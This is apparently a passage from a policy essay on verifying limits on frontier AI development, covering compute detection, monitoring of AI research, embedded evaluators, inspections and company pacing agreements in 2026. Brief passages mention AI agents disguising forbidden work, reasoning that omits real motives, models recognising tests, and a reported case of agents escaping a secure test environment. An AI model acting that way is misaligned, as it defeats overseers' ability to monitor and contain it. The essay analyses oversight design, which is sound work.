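|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Now | Poor below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations of almost any kind | Now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Now, with permission | Misses undeclared sites |
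| Limits on data flow between chips | Prevents large conventional training runs | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that need less communication |
| Network taps and repeated work | Which models the chips run, and how | After pilots and attempts to break them | Needs guarded buildings and secure computers |
| Security built into chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Years, and perhaps new chips | Governments may not trust the manufacturer |

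The main assessments differ over how much governments could verify today. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. They admit that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they expect closer inspections to make up for this.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

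Much of this difference comes from the politics that each report assumes. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders badly want an agreement and will let inspectors in. The Oxford report deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that secret work too. Human inspectors are much less useful in a data centre that also handles a country's military secrets.

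Harack and colleagues find that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. Some agreements would need only existing hardware. Rules for data centres would need special monitoring devices and a jointly checked data centre that could repeat work privately. Rules on mobile AI devices, especially weapons, would face severe technical and political barriers. They also find that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

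The two reports agree that governments could eventually verify limits on large data centres, but Aaron Scher helped write both, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would double almost 17 times in the five years before the monitoring was ready.

Engineers have begun to build some of the verification equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. These experiments are useful, but they are much smaller than a data centre, and neither has yet shown that the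 equipment could withstand a hostile government that owned the building.

The field is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on a minimum design but were short of money and skilled engineers. They found almost no research on treaty verification in mainland China, which matters because China would have to trust the equipment too. American, Chinese and British researchers have together written *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for research and testing that both countries can trust.

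### Would a covert project be caught?

Suppose a treaty has five independent ways to detect a covert project, each with a 20% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, within a year and 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, within two years. That is encouraging given how weak each method is alone, but the project might finish before it is found. If the 10,000 H100s were already running, the chance of catching them before they reached 10^26 FLOP would be about 59%.

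Real methods are not independent, because whatever defeats one often defeats others. A small site needs fewer chips, less power and less cooling, and employs fewer people who might talk. A government that controls the power company probably controls the customs records as well. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, and each method has a 40% chance of finding any given careless project in a year. The other half are so careful that no method ever finds them. Each method alone still finds 20% of all projects in the first year, but the five together find only 46%, and only 50% after two years. Waiting longer hardly helps, because nearly all the projects still hidden are the careful ones.

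This changes how severe the penalty has to be. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a version of the earlier deterrence rule that counts the gain only if the cheater escapes. A rational government then cheats only if p × L < (1 − p) × G, where p is the chance of being caught. A loss worth an eighth of the gain is enough to deter it if p is 89%, but the loss has to be as large as the gain if p is 50%.

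Inspectors can also combine methods. A blurry satellite image might prove nothing by itself but help them decide whom to interview. A covert project has to evade every method every day, including while it is collecting chips and building the site. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, since a single mistake could expose a government that wants to look compliant.

MIRI is optimistic for similar reasons and thinks the obstacle is a lack of political will rather than physics. One reader asked what would stop a rich Latin American drug cartel from hiring AI researchers who want to carry on working. The reply was that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, and that few people have the skills, most of whom would be under heavy pressure not to join. That is plausible for a cartel but less so for a government, which has its own experts and may already own the chips.

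Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone is actively hiding them, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Governments could therefore be fairly confident of catching a project that tried to match the industry's biggest data centres, but much less confident of catching one that needed only 10,000 chips. The number of chips a project needs also falls as algorithms improve.

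Checks on hardware would do less to stop that improvement. MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so limits on chips alone would have blocked only about a third of them.

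## Verifying what researchers are working on

To limit algorithms as well as chips, inspectors would have to check what researchers are trying to find out, which is harder than counting hardware. An idea leaves little physical trace, and anyone who understands it can take it elsewhere from memory. The experiments that test ideas are often small. Permitted research can also look much like forbidden research, since improving a protein model and improving a chatbot may involve writing nearly the same code.

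In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Scher (2026) examines how governments might verify what researchers are working on. Scher uses MIRI's draft treaty as an example but takes no position on which research a treaty should ban.

### What makes research checkable

About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small.

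However, engineers at the leading companies report that many ideas that work well in small experiments do badly in large ones. A secret team with eight chips could find many promising ideas without learning which would work at larger scale. To find out, it would need a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this need for compute holds research back.

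Verification also depends on how many researchers a treaty would have to cover. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable, and that is few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

Most of those people would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and few researchers would risk prison. If progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 20% if effort fell to 10%, or 2% if it fell to 1%. At 20% a year, it would take about 26 years, instead of 2.6, before a training run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 10^26 at the start. The real slowdown would probably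 be smaller, since the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first and could have AI do much of the work. Still, a ban might achieve a lot even if inspectors could only partly enforce it.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue out of conviction. The paper lists 28 ways to catch or hinder them, in four groups, and informally ranks those within each group by weighing likely benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. It omits the least promising ideas, so Scher thinks even the lowest-ranked entries in the table are worth considering.

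| Group | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that review code | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Monitoring declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

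Whistleblowers can reveal projects that satellites would miss. Because money alone may not persuade someone inside a secret state laboratory to come forward, Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum as well.

Inspectors could also question researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country in the room. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which cannot refuse, but no country has ever used that power. Polygraph tests are a weaker option. The CIA requires its staff to take them, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable, so a suspicious result could only be a reason to investigate further.

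Inspectors could address the problem of small hidden clusters by checking declared training runs for new methods. A covert team might discover a better algorithm on a few dozen chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the algorithm, and inspectors would be watching most large clusters. If they found an unfamiliar method in the code of a declared run, they could ask where it came from. This would not stop a government that had a large hidden data centre.

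Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks of code and of the work AI models are doing, with a human called in only when something looks wrong. Software that watches everything on a researcher's computer is much more intrusive than whistleblowing, which intrudes on few people. Scher also warns that governments could turn some verification tools against political opponents or legitimate science.

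The main worry in the paper is secret data centres, because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that devise them. This worry grows as AI gets better at research. A covert project today needs scarce experts, any of whom might talk, but if AI did the research it would need only a few technicians, and whistleblowing would be much less useful. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. Interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowing could start almost immediately, but most checks on how chips are used still need a lot of development.

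### Evaluators inside the company

One way to monitor a company's research is to place outsiders there permanently. Amodei calls them "embedded evaluators" and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators would have the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. They could also see abandoned experiments or changes of plan that nobody outside the company would hear about.

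Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it for money. The team consists of six METR employees, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

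METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives an idea of what such a team can learn, although most of the work came before that announcement. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

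Access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report showed METR more uncertainty than the public version did. The public version, released in August, put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

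METR could not settle the question, though, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If the law had forbidden AI from more than doubling the pace of a company's research, even the best-placed outsiders could not have said whether Anthropic was breaking it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support either. Companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Rules about things evaluators can count would be easier to check. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes that auditors check how a company divides its compute between customers and research.

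### Who the evaluators answer to

Evaluators who spend months in a company may come to see things as its staff do, or may avoid findings that would cost them their access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is already too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

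METR seems to have acted independently so far. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the study, but no payment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But good conduct by one small group is weak protection, and Gyges's point about authority still holds.

The terms of access therefore matter. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. For the study of research speed, METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

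OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of employee-level access because each group sees only what its own assessment needs. One of the groups, Apollo Research, can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The restriction may be a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a safety report, but it would seriously handicap someone checking a ban on research, because the first sign of a violation may well be a remark from a worried engineer.

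Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could stop companies from revoking the evaluators' access. A law could also have a public body choose the evaluators and move them between companies every year or two, before they get too comfortable. The shortage of evaluators would be harder to fix, because someone able to recognise a new training method in a large body of code could usually earn far more by inventing one.

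### Inspectors from a rival country

An American nonprofit's word would not satisfy the Chinese government. "Whole-Lab Inspection", a proposal published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, would have inspectors from the United States and China work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code repositories and records of chip activity, but they could not change anything.

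The proposal needs little new technology because companies already collect most of this information. They log their experiments to keep track of compute, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could check that AI agents were not working alone for longer than the rules allow or starting training runs by themselves. They could also examine the datasets used in later stages of training, which show what abilities a company is trying to improve. A treaty could then permit work on medicine while forbidding work on general skills.

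Both countries would be handing over their companies' secrets. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and post breakthroughs on company chat, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. But the companies still act as if they have secrets to protect. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which would be pointless if they already had it. An inspector who could read the whole repository every day would also learn more than a spy, who tends to get only fragments.

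Sharing secrets with a rival also conflicts with another way of enforcing a ban. Scher wants companies to guard their current algorithms and data closely, because every extra group that has them could start a covert project. Whole-Lab Inspection would give two governments access to the methods of every major company. Neither could openly use them while the agreement lasted, but if it collapsed, each would resume research with the other's best ideas. The country in the lead would have more to lose and would probably be more reluctant to agree.

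Evaluators can also lose secrets accidentally. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for running public models in March 2026, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A body that held every frontier company's code would attract much more capable attackers.

AI could do some of the reading instead. In Scher's version, an AI system searches a company's code and documents and reports to the inspectors only whether it found anything forbidden. Both governments would have to be sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tampered with it or learned how to fool it. Checking computing jobs without seeing their contents poses a similar problem, and the same kind of sealed, jointly guarded computers might help here.

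### When AI does the research

People often develop and discuss ideas without leaving a record, but an AI agent runs on chips, and its owner can log every instruction it receives, every experiment it runs and most of the reasoning it writes down. Outsiders have already seen some of this material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

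Scher thinks automating AI research would both help and hinder inspectors. Reading all of an AI system's reasoning raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring an employee that closely. But anyone with an AI researcher's files can copy it, and a small one may run on an ordinary home computer. On monitored chips, a user could describe forbidden work as something innocent, and an AI agent might do so without being asked. The agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove a decision.

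The number of records is another difficulty. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, and 100 of them are forbidden research. A screening program that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 tasks a day, of which 90 would be violations. If each flagged task took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy about 210 inspectors full time. Passing the flagged tasks through a second, equally accurate program whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would leave about 180 for four inspectors to check, including 81 of the violations.

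Two programs built on similar models would tend to make the same mistakes, however, and a cheater who could fool one could probably fool both. Inspectors could use programs from different developers and personally read a random sample of the unflagged tasks. They would also have many chances to catch a cheater, because a research project that produces 100 forbidden tasks a day for months has to disguise nearly all of them.

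Automation should make declared companies easier to audit if they keep complete logs and run their agents on chips inspectors know about, but it makes hidden projects harder to find. If METR is right that AI already causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, both effects have begun.

### A drug-discovery laboratory under suspicion

Redirecting research depends on being able to tell medical AI from general AI inside a working laboratory. Suppose a treaty licenses a laboratory to train models for drug discovery on 2,000 H100s. An employee reports that one team is working on general AI, and inspectors arrive the next morning.

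Inspectors would probably begin with the staff. Redirection is supposed to move people from chatbot companies into medicine, so the team might include 12 of them, even though that looks suspicious. Separate interviews would reveal more. Inspectors could ask each person what the team's last three experiments were for and how managers decide whether an experiment has succeeded, then compare the answers. If some people talk about binding to a protein and others about solving problems in general, somebody misunderstands the project or is lying about it.

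A laboratory might train a model on equal parts scientific papers, molecular data and computer code. It could explain that the model has to read papers and write programs to analyse experiments, and this may well be true. Scher mentions a possible rule limiting code to 5% of the training data, which this laboratory would clearly break. But inspectors would also have to confirm that the laboratory trained on the data it showed them, and the methods for doing that are not ready.

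Next they would read the team's own code and find a new way of rewarding a model for solving problems in many steps. The method works equally well whether the reward comes from a successful molecule or a correct computer program, so they could not tell from the code alone which use the team had in mind. Earlier versions, notes and messages might indicate it, for example a message that says "try this on the molecules later".

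The laboratory also tests every new version of the model on programming and AI research, and the scores keep rising. This looks more damaging, but the laboratory replies that its licence requires these tests, because regulators want to know if a medical model is gaining other abilities. A laboratory that was cheating would run the same tests to measure its progress, so inspectors could look at what the team did with the results. If it repeatedly kept the version that programmed best over the one that designed the best molecules, raising the test scores had become its goal. Inspectors should also run their own tests, though a low score would prove little, since models can recognise tests and nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

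The compute records would be good at ruling out a large secret training run but much worse at ruling out research. If 5% of the laboratory's chip time is unexplained, that is equivalent to 100 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took 10^21 FLOP or less, which the same chips could perform in seven hours. Patterns in power and memory use may show whether a chip is training a model or running one, but not whether the model is being used to study tumours or to write better AI.

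Together, this evidence might reveal a clumsy deception. But a careful laboratory would say that it is building an agent to plan and analyse drug experiments, and all the evidence would be consistent with that claim. The claim might even be sincere. A good drug research agent needs to read, reason and program, so it may be a general AI system whatever its makers want it for.

A regulator could avoid much of the argument over motives by basing the licence on what inspectors can see. The licence could limit the share of code in the training data, set a maximum score on tests of AI research, and treat any unlogged job as a violation. It could also require the laboratory to register its research plans in advance, as scientists do before a clinical trial. The team could not then excuse forbidden work as an accident, because leaving an experiment out of the plan would itself break the rules. However,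 honest laboratories would lose some of the most useful tools for finding drugs.

The licence would still not prevent an accidental discovery like the transformer, which came out of work on translation. Regulators could review the paper before publication and hold it back, but the team would already know how the method works.

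## Getting companies to hold back together

In 2026 the United States government had no licence like this for general AI, so American companies that wanted to slow down had to do so alone or by agreement with each other. Several of their leaders said that year that they wanted to slow down, but a simple game-theory model shows why they might race anyway.

### Why a worried company may still race

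Two equally matched companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 5. If either or both race, there is also a chance p of a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 20, which reduces both expected payoffs by 20p.

| What happens | Value to A | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 |
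|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races alone | 10 − 20p | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 5 − 20p | 3 | −1 |
| B races alone | −20p | −2 | −6 |

When p is 0.1, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gives A 8 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of −2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, half of what they would get if both held back.

If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too when p is above 0.2. At p = 0.3, for example, A gets 6 by holding back and 4 by racing. But A still prefers to race if B races, so it has to guess what B will do. A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 5 / (1 + 20p) likely to do so, which is 71% when p is 0.3. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If A has three rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 73%.

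Verification can give A that confidence. It can help even when p is 0.1, if it works quickly enough for B to catch A cheating and start racing too. When that happens, A ends up with 3 instead of 8, so A does better by holding back if the chance of being caught that early is above 40%.

However, if verification shows that B is racing, A has no reason to hold back. Racing is then worth 5 more to A at any value of p, even if disaster is certain, because A's restraint doesn't lower the chance of disaster. If two companies racing were more dangerous than one, A might hold back alone, but only if this cut the chance of disaster by more than 25 percentage points.

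The companies may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks p is 0.3 and B thinks it is 0.1, B will race unless something stops it, and A will race because B does. Sharing evidence about accidents might raise B's estimate, but it might instead lower A's. A law could work without any agreement about the danger if it reliably took more than 5 from any company that raced, because holding back would then be the better choice at every value of p.

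### From an option to pause to a plan for pacing

Anthropic's call on 4 June for an option to pause fits this game well. The company warned that without coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. It promised research on how companies could check that their rivals had stopped. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted democratic governments to make the rules.

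The Internet Governance Project, a research group, replied that Anthropic had recognised the collective action problem without solving it, and that every company and state would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium. The group had once campaigned for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and had learned that designing an institution is easier than getting rivals to commit to it. The warning is fair, but the strength of the incentive depends on how dangerous the parties believe AI to be. In the game, the incentive disappears above p = 0.2, as long as each company trusts the other to hold back.

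In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is good evidence that people inside the companies think they are in a situation like the game.

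Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
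3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out several levels of the third step in order of difficulty. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

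The first step would give companies some of the confidence the game requires. The second would turn that confidence into an agreement, though the essay left open how large the limits should be.

Amodei's rivals endorsed the plan within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m., and that evening Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also made the most specific promise, that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but none of the three said how much slower they would go.

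### Competition law

The second step runs into antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself for any reason, but if competitors agree to delay their products, courts may treat them as a cartel. The game shows why regulators are suspicious of such agreements. Even if p is zero, meaning AI poses no danger, each company gets 6 when both hold back and only 5 when both race. Companies might therefore agree to slow down to avoid the expense of competing, while claiming to do it for safety.

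On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

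The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Courts usually require more evidence than similar behaviour, and a few approving posts on social media do not clearly amount to one. But even a weak lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing with each other the numbers that the second step requires.

Safety might not be much of a defence under antitrust law. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous seems to rest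 on a similar argument. Companies could much more easily defend an agreement to share safety tests or report accidents, since neither limits how hard they compete.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in seeking both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of big technology companies, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

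Antitrust experts mostly think companies don't need an exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of the experts it asked wanted Congress to write one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation might handle safety concerns under existing law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

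Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. These would make cooperation safer, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

A company can also act alone and say that it will go further if others do, as Anthropic did in June. In the game, this promise is very useful because B learns that it won't be left behind if it holds back. But the FTC has treated some public offers between competitors as invitations to collude, so a more precise promise carries more legal risk.

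The safest way around the problem is for a government to set the limit. Companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another, and American law generally protects their right to lobby for it together. A law could also impose the penalty that makes holding back worthwhile for a company that doubts the danger. OpenAI took roughly this position in June. The approach depends, however, on a government that wants to slow AI down.

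### The Accord, the delay and the evidence of slowing

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

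The White House has also considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But even a binding version would not slow companies down, because its commitments concern how carefully they build AI rather than how fast. A company could keep all of them while doubling its spending on research.

The commitments may still make AI safer, but in the game, lowering the danger from 0.3 to 0.1 makes racing more attractive. Two companies racing at 0.1 are much better off than two racing at 0.3, though harder to stop.

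The table separates what the leaders of four companies said about pacing from what the companies had done by early December.

| Company | What its leader said | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must pace the frontier | Gave METR employee-like access, delayed its next pretraining run and adopted a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to match the evaluators | Began a pilot with four outside groups, paused training after an accident and postponed its stock-market listing |
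| Google | The direction is correct | Signed the Accord, as all four did |
| SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Signed the Accord |

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company voluntarily slowing its own work. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two claims are compatible because a company can release its next model six weeks later while the rest of its research continues almost as before.

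Anthropic, which had joined the stock market on 19 November, saw its shares rise 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but the rise is at least weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that waits.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. A company has good reasons to stop after such an accident whatever its rivals do, so the pause is weak evidence about whether companies can hold back together. Postponing the listing reduces pressure from investors but does not by itself slow research. No comparable delay at Google or SpaceX seems to have become public.

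The industry showed no clear sign of slowing. METR's November findings on time horizons and on the pace of Anthropic's research both pointed to acceleration. Most of that evidence predates Anthropic's delay, so it cannot show what the delay achieved. A fall in the share of chips that companies use for research would be better evidence of a slowdown. Embedded evaluators could see that share, but outsiders cannot.

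### Whether companies should wait for rules

David Sacks, who helps lead the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, thinks companies need no new rules to slow down. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that since they are the frontier, they could "agree not to build" superintelligence. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). If they did not slow down voluntarily, he would conclude that they had only wanted to capture their regulators or influence the election.

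Sacks is right that any of these companies may slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can wait alone. But a company that holds back while the others race gets the worst result in the game, so its failure to slow down does not prove that its fears are fake. Sacks's own suggestion may also run into a legal problem, because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing not to build a product.

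Liability is a better argument. If a company that raced alone had to pay for its rival's losses as well as its own, racing at p = 0.1 would be worth 6 instead of 8, no more than holding back. If it also had to pay for the public's losses, holding back would be worth more. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and those catastrophes are the main reason for restraint. Sacks may think they are unlikely, since he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". He does support transparency and audit standards if the auditors are truly independent, according to Ifeng, a Chinese news site relaying a Bloomberg report.

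Dave Karpf, an academic who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, objects from the other side, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that AI companies should not police themselves. He believes that Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and that the company will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Like Gyges, he doubts that evaluators can check a company without government backing. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

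Amodei's second essay answers part of this criticism. In it, he calls for a law with mandatory testing and evaluators, and says a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. A company that only wanted weak rules would be unlikely to ask for that. Karpf could reply that Anthropic is still helping to write the rules it will have to follow, and that the law does not exist yet. His criticism is a strong argument against relying on voluntary measures for long, but a weaker one against accepting them now.

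Amodei also thinks voluntary steps spread. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match the evaluators fits this account. But rivals may copy an easy measure much more readily than a demanding one, and none is known to have matched the six-week delay.

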